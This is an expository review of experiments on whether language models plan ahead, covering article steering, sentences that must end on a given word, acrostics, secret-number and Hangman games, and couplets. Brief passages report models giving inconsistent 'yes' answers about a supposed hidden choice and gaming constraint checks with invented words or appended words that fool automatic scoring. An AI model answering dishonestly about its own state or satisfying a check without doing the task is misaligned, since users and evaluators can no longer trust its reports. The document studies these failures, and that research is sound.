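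They steered as they had with couplets. They computed the direction from 13 questions per noun and added it at one token near the end of a new question, usually its last word. When the question called for "an eye" and they steered towards "heart", the model answered "heart" more often. It also wrote "a" more often and "an" less often before it reached the noun. The frequencies of "a" and "an" shifted as expected in all 23 models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters.

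On the suggestive questions, steering produced the new noun much less often than a question about that noun would have, probably because the rest of the question still pointed to the original answer and the model could still use it at later positions. Steering worked better on neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?", to which both "an elephant" and "a whale" are reasonable answers. On these questions, steering also had a stronger effect on the instruction-trained models than on the base versions.

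The breadth of this result is valuable, but the design leaves some doubt about its cause. Every pair has one "an" noun and one "a" noun, so the difference between their average states may contain a signal for the article as well as one for the noun, and steering could have changed the two words separately. A useful control would be to steer between nouns that take the same article, such as "eye" and "ear", which should change the noun but not the article. Even if it did, and steering from "eye" to "heart" still changed the article, an article signal could be responsible. The tester would therefore also want to remove the component common to all "an" nouns from the steering direction. If changing the noun still changed the article to match, the model must be working out the article from the noun.

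The two experiments measure different things, so the finding that even models with 1 billion parameters respond to steering is compatible with the complete failure of the smallest Qwen3 models. Steering can shift how often a model writes "an" even if "an" is rarely its top choice without steering.

### The sound of the next word

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the first sound of the next word, not its spelling, so English has "an hour" but "a university". In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) asked where a model trained only on text stores information about sound. They studied three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

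The researchers began with token embeddings, the vectors into which a model first turns each token. They trained a simple classifier to separate words that begin with a vowel from words that begin with a consonant, using about 9,000 tokens whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana". Then they tested it on exceptions such as "hour", "honor" and "university", where going by the first letter gives the wrong answer. The classifier got all 41 exceptions right for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma. It relied on a single direction *d* in the embedding space. After the researchers removed *d*, a new classifier did no better than chance.

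This direction may represent something closer to "takes 'an'" than to sound, because the researchers had no pronunciations for so many tokens and instead labelled each word by the article that precedes it in Wikipedia. One of their experiments also suggests this. When they asked the models whether a word begins with a vowel sound, changing the word's position along *d* had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the answer. The distinction hardly matters for choosing an article, but "sound direction" is a slightly stronger name than the evidence supports.

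To see whether models use the direction, Kim and Lee adapted the "wug test", in which people form the plural of invented words such as "wug" and so reveal whether they know the rule or have only memorised examples. The researchers made 500 artificial embeddings that resemble those of real words but match none of them. From each they removed the component along *d*, leaving *z*, and then added back a chosen amount α:

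*z*(α) = *z* + α*d*.

They assigned this vector to an unused token, put the token into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...", and asked for an English translation beginning "I saw". The Chinese sentence doesn't indicate which English article to use. When α was set to the average for words that start with a consonant, the models nearly always chose "a". When it was set to the average for words that start with a vowel, they mostly chose "an", though by a smaller margin. Nothing else about the invented word changed, so the direction must have caused the switch.

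This shows that the models apply a general rule to words that were not in their training data. It doesn't test whether they choose a word in advance, because the invented word was already in the prompt and the translation task required it to come next.

Kim and Lee examined the position just before an article in ordinary Wikipedia text. They trained a linear map to predict, from the model's state there, its final state one token later, when it is about to output the word after the article. In the late layers, the correct word was among the map's top five predictions about 90 percent of the time, much more often than at random positions. In the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 82 percent before articles and 45 percent elsewhere. These figures cover only places where the model's own top predictions matched both the article and the following word in the text. This filter probably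 favours stock phrases such as "as a result", so the share for articles in general must be lower.

Finally, they used the map in reverse to translate *d* into a direction *s* at the position before the article. They replaced the state *h* with

*h* − (*h* · *s*)*s* + α*s*,

which removes whatever the state contained along *s* and puts in a fixed amount, the average for the other article. At the best layers this flipped the model's preferred article in 84 to 90 percent of cases in the small models, and in 86 percent in the 70-billion model. French and Italian models gave similar results for "le" or "la" against "l'" and for "un" against "uno", which also depend on the next word's sound, with flips in 75 and 66 percent of cases.

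Kim and Lee conclude that the model forecasts the next word and chooses the article to match that word's sound. The forecast and the flips fit this account, but they don't fully establish the link between them. The flips occurred only in the last layers, where little computation remains before the output, so a direction that simply made "an" more likely and "a" less likely would have produced them too. Blocking every indirect effect, as Hanna and Ameisen did in their control, would help separate the two explanations. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their method doesn't identify the exact computation. A forecast with the right word in its top five is also compatible with several candidate nouns being active at once, as in the summing method.

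### Whether "an accountant" is a single stored phrase

A sceptic might accept the results of all these interventions and still deny that they show planning. Models often write one word as several tokens, and no one would say that a model plans "accountant" when it writes "acc". If the model has learned to treat "an accountant" as a single unit, then "an" is just the first part of that unit, and the features for "accountant" promote "an" in the same way that they promote "acc".

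Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where models also prepare for the second word. The subtraction rules out a stored link from the description to the answer, but the reply is weakened because "is 1" is also a common sequence, and a model could work out the number and then retrieve the pair as a unit.

Forcing the wrong verb gives a better test. If a model stores "is 1" as one item, it should have trouble producing the 1 after "are". Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter model chose "is" perfectly when it picked the verb itself, yet it still gave the correct number almost every time after a supplied "are", so it doesn't treat the verb and number as one item. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models often changed the number to suit the verb. A stored pair would explain this, but so would a stronger tendency to write grammatical sentences, so the result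 doesn't show whether the larger models store the verb and number together.

One of the questions in a small experiment by Maar and colleagues on Gemma 3 27B starts with 7 keys, of which 4 were lost, and the answer begins "Now there". Steering at the question mark towards the answer 1 made the model write "is" in 93 percent of samples and "1" in 58 percent. Adding "is" to the prompt without steering never produced a "1". The steering must therefore have carried some information about the number itself, because "is" alone would have led to "1" if the two formed a unit.

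Steering had an unusually large effect on that prompt, however. Over all test questions with the answer 3, it changed the verb to "is" in only 9.4 percent of cases and the number to 1 in 9.0 percent. In the other direction, it changed "is" to "are" in 53 percent of cases but never changed the number to 3, as one would expect if the model had a separate signal for singular or plural. Maar and colleagues would class the use of such a signal as improvisation, since it determines the verb without representing the answer. The "is" and "are" experiments are therefore evidence against a stored phrase, but they don't show whether the verb depends on the number "1" or only on the answer being singular.

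The article experiments give more direct evidence against the sceptic's view. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the expected noun straight after it in 30 to 40 percent of cases, producing phrases like "a accountant". They could not have done this if they had stored "an accountant" only as a single unit. In Kim and Lee's wug test, the models chose "an" for tokens that had never appeared with any article in training. Models may still store some common phrases whole, but they don't need a stored phrase to get the article right.

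### Human readers

Psychologists used this feature of English to study people long before anyone used it to study language models. In an influential 2005 experiment, volunteers read sentences one word at a time while electrodes recorded their brain activity. One sentence began "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly" and continued with either "a kite" or the less expected "an airplane". The researchers measured the N400, a negative swing in the brain's electrical signal about 400 milliseconds after a word, which is larger when the word is harder to process. Unexpected nouns produced a larger N400, and so did unexpected articles. Since "a" and "an" mean the same thing, the natural explanation was that readers had already anticipated "kite", including its first sound.

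*Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension* (Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment in nine laboratories with 334 participants, more than ten times the original number. The effect on nouns was clear, with the signal changing by 2.22 microvolts from a completely unexpected noun to a completely expected one. For articles the change was 0.29 microvolts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.67, so the effect is small and may be zero. Participants noticed errors such as "an kite", so they had not overlooked the articles.

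According to the review *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability*, differences in method and analysis may limit how much the failed replication shows. A later experiment that measured response times instead of brain activity did find that unexpected articles slow readers down.

The comparison with models is limited because these people were reading someone else's sentence and could wait to see which noun came next, while the models were writing their own and had to continue from whichever article they chose. But in both cases, being able to predict a noun did not guarantee using that prediction to handle the word before it. The small Qwen3 models could often supply the right noun but still wrote "a" every time, and the readers in the replication clearly expected certain nouns but reacted little, if at all, to the article.

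### How far ahead the article looks

Nieuwland and colleagues also point out a limit of the article test that applies equally to models. An unexpected "an" doesn't rule out "kite", because the sentence may go on with "an old kite". The article depends on the next word, and in large collections of English text a noun directly follows "a" or "an" only 33 percent of the time. When a model writes "an experienced accountant", it has prepared for "experienced", but the article doesn't show whether it had also chosen "accountant".

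The lookahead distance in these experiments is therefore usually one word, which is the article, the verb before "1" or the Chinese measure word. Maar and colleagues intervened a few tokens earlier, at the end of the question, but the prompt supplied the tokens in between (a line break and the label "Answer:"), so the model still had only the article to adapt.

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, so the test works only when the noun comes immediately after the article. In Spanish, "la" commits the writer to a feminine noun even if an adjective comes first, so gender agreement could in principle reveal a noun chosen several words ahead. The Spanish experiment on Qwen3 didn't test this, because the models often chose the wrong article even when the noun came immediately after it.

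## Ending a sentence on a required word

The choice between "a" and "an" usually tests planning only one word ahead. A request such as "write a sentence ending in 'apple'" can test planning further ahead, because the rest of the sentence comes before the target word. A short program can check the last word of a thousand answers. The tester only has to strip the final punctuation, decide whether "apples" counts, and set a minimum length so that the model can't answer "I ate an apple" every time.

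The main limit of the test is that the prompt supplies the target word. The model doesn't have to choose "apple" or keep it in memory, because attention can read the word from the prompt at every step. The test can show only whether the coming word shapes the lead-in. Writing a rhyme is more demanding because the model also has to find the word itself.

### Writing until the word fits

A model that improvises can pass the basic version of this test, ending a sentence on "apple", with almost no planning. It starts a sentence about anything, and the instruction makes "apple" a little more likely wherever a noun could come next. Eventually the word fits, and the model writes it and adds a full stop. At each step it only has to check whether "apple" fits there and whether the sentence could stop.

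This works because the model chooses how long the sentence is. Suppose, for illustration, that "apple" has a one-in-three chance of fitting at each noun position, independently of the others. The chance that it fits at at least one of the first six noun positions is 1 − (2/3)^6, or about 91 percent. If the sentence has to end at one particular noun position, the chance falls to 33 percent, even though the model's ability to plan hasn't changed.

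A model can also pass the test without planning ahead by quoting the required word. "The last word of this sentence is apple" follows the rule, but the same lead-in would work for any word. Testers should forbid such answers or count them separately.

### Taking the freedom away

Harder versions of the test remove some of the freedom that an improviser depends on. From the mildest to the strictest, they are roughly these:

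1. **Several sentences with set endings.** The model has to fit, say, "convention", "president" and "Wisconsin" into one paragraph, so it can't pick the easiest subject for each word. It can still ramble within each sentence until the word fits.
2. **A rare or ungainly last word.** Few sentences end in "of", so the model has to build a phrase that allows it, such as "nothing to be afraid of". Waiting for a suitable place takes much longer.
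3. **A fixed opening that fits the ending badly.** If the sentence must start with "The submarine's reactor" and end in "apple", the model can't begin in an orchard. This also removes a false sign of planning, because "apple" in the prompt can bring orchards to the page by association alone.
4. **An exact word count plus a last word.** The model can no longer wait. If the last position arrives and "apple" doesn't fit, it has to break one of the rules or write a bad sentence.

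The order of difficulty is approximate, since a very awkward opening can be harder than a generous word count. Models often miscount, so a cap such as "at most seven words" can be better than an exact count. It constrains the lead-in to a similar degree and requires less precise counting. Testers can also combine the versions.

Some rules about a sentence's last word don't require planning ahead, even if they seem to. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes a rule that the last word of each sentence must be the first word of the next, and another that every sentence must end on a different word. A model can usually follow the first by repeating the word it has just written, and the second by avoiding words that ended earlier sentences.

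### One sentence, word by word

Suppose the prompt asks for a sentence of exactly seven words that begins with "The dentist" and ends with "apple". Without the length requirement, the model might write "The dentist told me to eat an apple", which has eight words.

The third word, "told", does no harm. The sentence can still end correctly, for example as "The dentist told me about her apple". The fourth word, "me", leaves the same route open. The trouble starts at the fifth word. If the model writes "to", it has room for only one more word before "apple", and "to eat apple" is not good English. It has to write something like "about" instead. The fifth word is therefore where preparation first becomes unavoidable, and only two words, "about her", separate that decision from the target. (A quotation would still rescue the sentence, as in "The dentist told me to say apple".)

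Without the word count, "to" would be harmless, because the model could use one more word. Even a wrong article wouldn't matter, since the model could follow "a" with "crisp apple". So in the basic version of the test, the model doesn't have to prepare for the target when writing the words before it.

Changing the target word, as with "bridge" and "towpath", can show what the model is preparing for. "The dentist told me to eat quickly" has the right length, so a model that prepares should write "to" more often when the target is "quickly" than when it is "apple". But "orange" would rule out "to" just as "apple" does, so this comparison can show only that the model prepared for a certain kind of word. The test could show that it prepared for "apple" in particular only if the lead-in suited "apple" better than other nouns of the same type.

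### Scores without reasoning

*COLLIE* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known scores on such tasks. Its benchmark has 2,080 items of 13 kinds. A program takes the words and lengths for each rule from a real passage in Wikipedia, news articles or old books, so every item has at least one natural answer. Some items require a paragraph whose sentences end on given words, and others require a passage whose paragraphs end on given sentences. A harder kind sets the exact length of a sentence and the words at several numbered positions, sometimes including the last.

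A July 2023 paper tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 did best, scoring 50.9 percent over the whole benchmark. It succeeded every time when sentences had to begin with a given word, but only 40 to 60 percent of the time when they had to end with one. The other four models almost never ended sentences with the required word. No model did well when required words had to appear at arbitrary positions.

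The contrast between first and last words would be expected if models don't prepare much, since a first word needs no lead-in. But the items differed in more than the word's position. Those about first words used the same word for every sentence, while those about last words used a different word for each and also fixed the number of sentences. A fairer test would ask for one sentence at a time and change only the position of the word.

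Grand and colleagues tested newer models on the Wikipedia items in 2025. The table gives their results for three-sentence paragraphs with required last words, and for single sentences with an exact length and required words at specific positions.

| Model | Written reasoning | Three set endings | Exact length and set positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | No | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 33% | 0% |
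| GPT-4o | No | 51% | 3% |
| o1 | Yes | 83% | 98% |

A paragraph counts as a success only if all three sentences end correctly, so the success rate for paragraphs is lower than the rate for individual sentences. If each ending's success is independent of the others, GPT-4o's 51 percent corresponds to about 80 percent per sentence. Including given words anywhere in a sentence was much easier, and GPT-4o did that 96 percent of the time. Even the tiny Llama model got the first words of sentences right in 88 percent of its attempts, though it was tested on only nine items.

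GPT-4o's fall from 51 to 3 percent fits the idea that the model depends on being able to wait. But the harder task also requires counting and specifies several words in one sentence, either of which could explain the fall.

The same study shows that selecting among many attempts can produce suitable lead-ins without any planning by the model that writes them. GPT-4o wrote a program that ran many copies of the small Llama model in parallel and compared them each time they reached a required word. If "Glasgow" had to be the fourth word, the program tended to keep "The students at Glasgow" and drop "The big brown Glasgow". This raised Llama's score on the task with set positions from 0 to 81 percent. Its lead-ins suited the required words better because the program had discarded many that suited them less. The results were often clumsy, and an AI judge gave them an average of 4.7 out of 10 for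 coherence, compared with 6.5 for o1.

### Scores with reasoning

Models that reason in writing before answering have nearly solved COLLIE. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives 99.0 percent for GPT-5 and 96.9 percent for GPT-5 nano, the smallest version, both at high reasoning effort. The older o3 scored 98.4 percent. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 65.8 percent, and its two smaller versions scored 54.6 and 42.5 percent.

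These scores cover the whole benchmark, so they don't show how often GPT-4.1 ended a sentence correctly. The near-perfect scores are also weak evidence of what a model can do in a single pass, because those models could write drafts first. GPT-5 has a setting that keeps reasoning to a minimum, but OpenAI gave no COLLIE score for it. These appear to be the latest published COLLIE scores, so it isn't known how well the leading models of 2026 do with reasoning switched off, though testing this would be inexpensive.

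GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also differ in their training, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap between them. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) makes a better comparison by testing the same models with and without reasoning. It used five Qwen3 models and IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with checkable rules such as "no commas". Overall, reasoning slightly lowered the scores. It raised them by 5.3 percentage points on rules that require counting or coordinating parts of the answer, and lowered them by 8.5 points on rules about exact local form, where one stray token is enough to fail. Much of that 8.5-point loss came from changes in answer length. In pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss was only about 2 points.

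Senthil Kumar sorted the rules into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split between them partly reflects how he chose the groups. However, the same groups also showed the split in all four models he tested from another family, Tencent's Hunyuan. Ending a sentence on a required word shares features with both groups, because the model has to coordinate the whole sentence and also get one exact word right. Reasoning could help with one and hurt the other, and only testing the same model with and without reasoning can show which effect is larger.

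### What the failures suggest

Failed answers are often more informative than the score. In one common type, the model uses the required word before the end of the sentence, as in "She gave the apple to her brother". It puts "apple" in the first suitable place, as if the instruction were only to include the word. This suggests that the required position had little influence on the lead-in, and it is the error we would expect from a model that copies words from its prompt.

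The opposite error is to write the word too late. In an example from Yao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had to put "mankind" at a set position inside a sentence, but it wrote a sentence that was too long and ended with "mankind". The model seems to have kept writing until the word fit.

A word added to a finished sentence, as in "She walked home in the rain, apple", suggests that the model applied the rule at the last position but wrote the earlier words without regard to it. Automatic scoring would count this sentence as a success. Similarly, when a rule fixed certain letters of a word, GPT-4 sometimes invented a word, such as "coordinasor", to come closer to meeting the rule.

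A wrong word count is the hardest failure to interpret. "The dentist told me to eat an apple" is one word too long. The model may have failed to prepare for the ending at the fifth word and then exceeded the length to keep the sentence grammatical, or it may have miscounted. Chen and Wan found that GPT-4 missed a requested sentence length by 0.6 words on average, even with no required ending. It was exactly right about half the time, so its misses were off by about 1.2 words on average. The tester should therefore also request the same lengths without a required last word and measure how much more often the model fails with one.

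Models don't seem to fail mainly because they misunderstand the task. On an early version of COLLIE, GPT-4 scored 40.7 percent with no solved example in the prompt and 39.4 percent with one. Telling it which rules it had broken helped, but its score over the whole benchmark levelled off at 66 percent after three rounds of feedback. It scored about the same when it had five independent attempts at each item and only one had to succeed.

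### Putting the word into the model instead of the prompt

All of these tests name the target word in the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen tried supplying it through the model's internal state instead. While studying couplets by Qwen3 models, they had noticed a few features that each promoted one specific word and were active before the model wrote it. For example, a feature for "night" was active before one model wrote "in the night". They wanted to know whether boosting such a feature in ordinary prose would make the model write only the word or also a lead-in that suited it.

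They used 100 fragments of 5 to 15 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, because a model continuing such a story probably has no strong plan of its own. For each model, they chose the ten words with the most features of this kind and set those features to three, five or seven times their original strength.

The researchers then checked the outputs in three ways. A program looked for the word. A Claude model judged whether the text was coherent up to that word. It agreed with human judgements on 80 percent of a sample, and its errors were mostly failures to notice incoherent text. The researchers judged the lead-ins themselves, because Claude was unreliable at this. For each model, they read 100 outputs that had passed the first two checks and whose wording before the target differed from the normal continuation.

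In some outputs, the model adapted the earlier text to lead into the boosted word. One story normally continued "She saw a cat and started to follow it", but with the "night" feature boosted, it became "She saw a cat in the night". Boosting "dream" often led to "recurring dream" or "American dream". Larger models produced the boosted word more often and were more likely to adapt the text before it. But few outputs passed all three checks, and even the 14-billion-parameter model passed them only 10 percent of the time. Boosting a feature too strongly could make the model write the word where it made no sense, or write only that word.

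In the cat sentence, the text changed at "in", leaving only two words, "in the", between the last unchanged word and the target, "night". This is evidence that the model did more than wait for a place to put "night", because a model that was only waiting would have continued with "and started to follow it" until the word fit. If this is backward planning at all, it covers a very short distance. "In the night" is a stock phrase, and the researchers suspect, with high uncertainty, that the features work by promoting familiar phrases that end in the target word. Repeating the experiment with words that don't belong to any stock phrase would help to settle the matter, because the model would have to construct a lead-in instead of recalling one.

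## Acrostics and hidden words the model chooses itself

An acrostic is a poem in which the first letters of the lines spell a word. Writing one seems to require planning the whole poem around that word, but if the prompt supplies the word, a model needs almost no lookahead. Suppose the prompt asks for four lines on "lamp":

> Late in the evening the harbour is still.
> All of the boats have come back to the wall.
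> Men carry nets to the shed on the hill,
> Past the old dog, who ignores them all.

Before the third line, the model can read from the text that the word is "lamp" and that it has written two lines, so the next letter is M. It then needs a word beginning with M that can open a sentence about a harbour, such as "Men", "Mist" or "Most". The second line didn't have to prepare for any of these, and the model can write "Men" without considering that the fourth line will start with P. The rule only affects the next word, so a model can follow it equally well with or without planning ahead. The main exception is a sentence that runs over a line break. If the third line ended with "Men carry nets to the", the fourth would need to start with a word like "pier". A model can avoid this by ending its clauses where the lines end.

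Agarwal and Kann (2020), in *Acrostic Poem Generation*, built a system that worked this way. An older type of neural network wrote the poem word by word, and at the start of each line the program blocked every word that began with the wrong letter. Human readers rated the poems' fluency at 3.51 out of 5 with the block and only slightly higher, at 3.60, without it. The comparison probably understates how much the rule reduced fluency, because the network also received the letters as input and still mostly spelled the word without the block.

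The full system usually chose each line's first word from the five eligible words closest in meaning to the acrostic word. For "cake", it produced lines beginning "Chocolate", "Apples", "Kitchen" and "Eat". Readers compared its poems with those of a version that ignored the topic. In 21 of 40 cases they agreed that the full system's poem was closer to the acrostic word, and in 4 they chose the other poem. A poem can therefore suit its hidden word simply because the program picked related words one line at a time.

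### Letters at the ends of lines

The task changes if the last letters of the lines have to spell "lamp". The first line above already ends in L, but the second would have to end in A, and few common English words do. "All of the boats have come back to the" is a good lead-in because "marina" can follow it. But unless the line has a fixed length, the model can keep writing until something fits, as it can with a required last word. Here, any word with the right final letter will do.

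Fixing a line's first letter as well as its last adds little by itself, because the model can meet the first requirement with its opening word. It matters more in short lines, where the first word limits how the line can end. In a three-word line that starts and ends with A, "Always" can lead to "Always order pizza", while "Although" leaves hardly any way to finish. The tester should also ask for single words ending in A, to check that failures aren't caused by poor spelling.

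### Scores for recent models

There is little evidence on how well recent models write acrostics. Opper's *Meme Understanding*, a software vendor's test page, has one item asking for three lines of five words spelling "AIQ". One model got full marks with lines such as "Quiet quarters question quantum quicksilver". It used 630 output tokens for a fifteen-word poem, so it probably reasoned in writing first, and the result is weak evidence of what it can do in a single pass.

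Some benchmarks with related tasks don't test whether a model chooses a later word in advance. The "Acrostic" task in *LR^2Bench* (2025) is a puzzle in which the model solves clues and enters the letters in a grid. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) has rules about the first or last word of each sentence, but those rules give the model that word.

A low score on given-word acrostics would not be good evidence against planning, since models sometimes break rules that need no lookahead. In an example from *ComplexIF* (2026), the user asked for a softer version of a poem in which each sentence begins with the last word of the one before. Claude Opus 4.6 failed, although it only had to repeat a word it had just written.

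### When the model picks the word

A more informative prompt is "Write a four-line poem whose first letters spell a common English word, and don't name the word." The model can't read the word from this prompt. The lookahead could also be long, since a model that picked "hope" before starting would have to retain it through three lines, probably more than twenty tokens, before reaching the line that begins with E.

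A model that improvises can pass this test too. It can start with any common letter and then, at each line, choose a letter that keeps some word possible. After H and O, it could still spell "hold", "hole", "home", "hope" or "hour". The prompt should fix the number of lines, or the model could keep adding lines until the letters made a word.

A tester can find out when the word becomes settled by stopping a poem after its first *k* lines, letting the model finish it many times, and recording which words the completed poems spell. If they spell several different words, the word was not yet settled at that point. If nearly all of them spell one word, the model may have committed to it, or the word may be a strong default, the model's usual way to complete those letters. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) takes a similar approach to questions with a few possible answers. It tracks the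 model's own distribution over the answers and finds that this distribution settles before the answer appears in the text.

The counts below are invented. Three models, X, Y and Z, each finish two openings 100 times. Both openings have lines beginning with H and O, but one describes a sunrise after a storm and the other a lit window.

| Model | Opening | "hope" | "home" | "hold" | Other or no word |
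|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Sunrise | 37 | 30 | 16 | 17 |
| X | Window | 34 | 33 | 15 | 18 |
| Y | Sunrise | 92 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | Window | 90 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Z | Sunrise | 91 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Z | Window | 6 | 88 | 3 | 3 |

Model X had not chosen a word after two lines. Model Y nearly always writes "hope", which looks like a default. To check, the tester can have someone else write two lines on an unrelated subject, also beginning with H and O. If Y still completes "hope" about 90 percent of the time, the letters are enough to explain the result.

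The tester should also let Y write whole poems from the prompt alone (*k* = 0). If only 15 percent of them spell "hope", Y had not settled on that word before it started. If 90 percent do, the prompt already makes "hope" very likely, but the tester can't tell from the counts whether Y represents the word from the start or just picks a likely letter at each line. It is plausible that Y would default to one word, since *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) studies how models' poems collapse into a few forms. One of its examples, a haiku about prison, ends "Hope whispers softly".

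The tester may learn more by supplying a wrong letter. Suppose the tester adds a third line beginning with U, leaving "hour" as the only common word. If Y then starts the last line with E, spelling "houe", it is probably still following "hope". If Y starts it with R, the result is ambiguous, because a model that had chosen "hope" could have switched to "hour" after the U.

Model Z's word depends on the opening, so a single default can't explain the counts, but the theme might. A sunrise suggests hope and a lit window suggests home, and Z could use that association when it reaches the third line without having chosen a word earlier. The tester can write new openings on the same two subjects with different wording. If the counts stay the same, the theme is enough to explain them. If they change, something in the original wording mattered, but it still isn't clear whether Z had chosen the word.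 Finding out would require an intervention, such as replacing the state at the end of the sunrise opening with the state from the end of the window opening. If the third line then began with M instead of P, that state carried information about the coming letter. To show that it carried the whole word, the tester would need pairs such as "hope" and "hops", which differ only in the fourth letter.

The hidden word can also come from training. The post *A Novel Emergence of Meta-Awareness in LLM Fine-Tuning* describes a version of GPT-4 trained on replies in which the first letters of the lines spell "hello". None of the training examples described the pattern. When a user asked what was special about its replies, the model began its second line with "Every line starts with the next letter in 'Hello.'" This might mean that the model represented the word early. But a commenter on the post points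 out that the first line was generic and began with H, and the user's message began with "hello", so the model could have guessed the rest. In the original experiment, which had no such greeting, the model did not name the word until the third line, when H, E and L were already visible. A test with a word that is harder to guess would be more convincing.

### Thinking of a number or an object

Researchers have more often studied hidden choices by asking a model to think of something and then questioning it. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) described an early version, based on the game of twenty questions, in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. The user gives up, asks the model to reveal its object, and then regenerates the reply. Sometimes the model names a different object that also fits all its previous answers, which it could not do if it had fixed on one object at the start.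 The paper does not report how often this happens, but later studies measured the effect.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of an integer from 1 to 10 without saying it. They inserted a scripted reply in which the model confirmed that it had done so, and then asked about a single number, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 7?" They ran this 200 times for each of the ten numbers. If a model has a number in mind and answers honestly, its rates of answering "yes" must add up to 1:

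Σ P("yes" to *i*) = Σ P(the number is *i*) = 1.

Seven of the models never said "yes" to any number, so their totals were 0. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085 and said "yes" to 7 in 60.5 percent of trials. Its total was close to 1 only by coincidence, because it changed with the range. When the range was 1 to 3, the total was 2.18, so the model often confirmed numbers that could not all have been its choice. When the range was 1 to 40, the total was almost zero. If a total is far from 1, the answers don't come from an honestly reported choice. This is weaker evidence that the model favoured no number internally, because it might be reluctant to say "yes" even to a number it favoured.

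Huang and colleagues also asked two versions of GPT-4o to think of one of 60 objects and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The smaller version contradicted itself after 41 questions on average and the larger one after 75. When the researchers named the object at every step and also supplied the correct rankings, the larger model still contradicted itself in 72.5 percent of games. Many of the contradictions must therefore have come from mistakes in the comparisons, which casts doubt on the researchers' view that the main cause was the lack of a stable hidden object.

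A game scored only on contradictions also has the opposite problem, since a model can win without choosing a word. In the *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) version of twenty questions, the model wins if every answer is compatible with the earlier ones, and it can do this by checking which words are still possible.

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model secretly choose one of ten numbers and answer another model's questions. After every turn, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy which number the model had chosen, so that the question didn't affect the main game. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43 percent of turns and at least once in every game. When the model chose among objects instead of numbers, its answer changed on 23 percent of turns. Luo and colleagues interpret these changes as drift in the model's internal goal.

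Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that the models may have had no goal that could drift. In this version of the test, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B saw ten options and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so different runs could not contain different choices. The models could still have favoured the same option every time, but their later answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9 percent of the probability and the apparent drift almost disappeared, so they can evidently keep to a secret that is in the text. Shkolnikov's explanation fits the data better than a drifting goal, because repeated questioning produced similar changes when no option had been chosen.

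*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the acrostic procedure. The model hosted a game of Hangman, so it had to choose a secret word and show where each guessed letter appeared. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into branches. In one branch, they asked for the secret word. In each of the others, they asked whether it was a particular word, either the one revealed in the first branch or another that fitted the letters so far. A game counted as consistent only if the model had kept the word secret and confirmed the revealed word and no other. Four open models played 50 games each and were consistent in 2 to 12 percent of them. When the models could keep their private reasoning from earlier turns, they were consistent in 82 to 98 percent.

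Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model given only the public conversation can't guarantee both secrecy and consistency. Suppose the pattern is "\_A\_E" and the secret could be "game" or "late". If the player guesses T, the correct reply depends on the secret, but the model is given the same text in both cases, so it must reply with the same probabilities. The argument assumes the secret could have been either word. A model that always chose "game" could be consistent without private memory, so the proof rules out a choice that varies between games with the same text, but not a fixed default.

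These results don't necessarily apply to acrostics. In the number games, the model's first reply is the same whatever number it might choose, so choosing early doesn't help. In a self-chosen acrostic, the first letter rules out most words, and a model that looks ahead can avoid letters that are hard to complete into a word. The model could also choose a word partway through the poem, because each new line adds text that differs between samples.

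## Rhyming couplets judged from the text alone

The prompt for a rhyming couplet gives the model a first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", which sets the sound the second line should end on but not the word. The model has to find a word with that sound and write a line that leads to it. A couplet therefore tests looking ahead better than "write a sentence ending in 'apple'", where the model can copy the word from the prompt. The target word's position is also fairly predictable, because the second line should be about as long as the first and end on the rhyme.

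However, the free choice of word also helps a model that improvises. English has dozens of "-ight" words, including nouns, verbs and adjectives, so the model can usually fit one in soon. In a continuation of the "fright" line from Ma and Rui, "and hoped that dawn would end the night", the rhyme fits directly after "end the". If the model had written "end the storm" instead, it could still have rhymed by adding "that night". Ma and Rui's experiments suggest that most open models keep using the first line's last word while they write the second line.

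A correct rhyme is weak evidence of when the model chose the rhyming word, so the tester also has to measure how well the text leading to it suits that word.

### Scoring a rhyme

The usual scoring program looks up the last word of each line in the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, a free list of North American pronunciations, and compares the vowels and the consonants that follow them. The dictionary lists "fright" as F R AY T and "night" as N AY T. Both end in AY T, so the rhyme is strict. "Craze" and "page" share a vowel but not the final consonant, so they are a vowel-only rhyme. The program accepts "root" and "fruit" because it compares sounds rather than spellings.

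The table applies this rule to two of the sample couplets that Hanna and Ameisen print for Qwen3. The couplets' first lines end in "where vows take root" and "in the quietest breath".

| Qwen3 model | Rhyme for "root" | Score | Rhyme for "breath" | Score |
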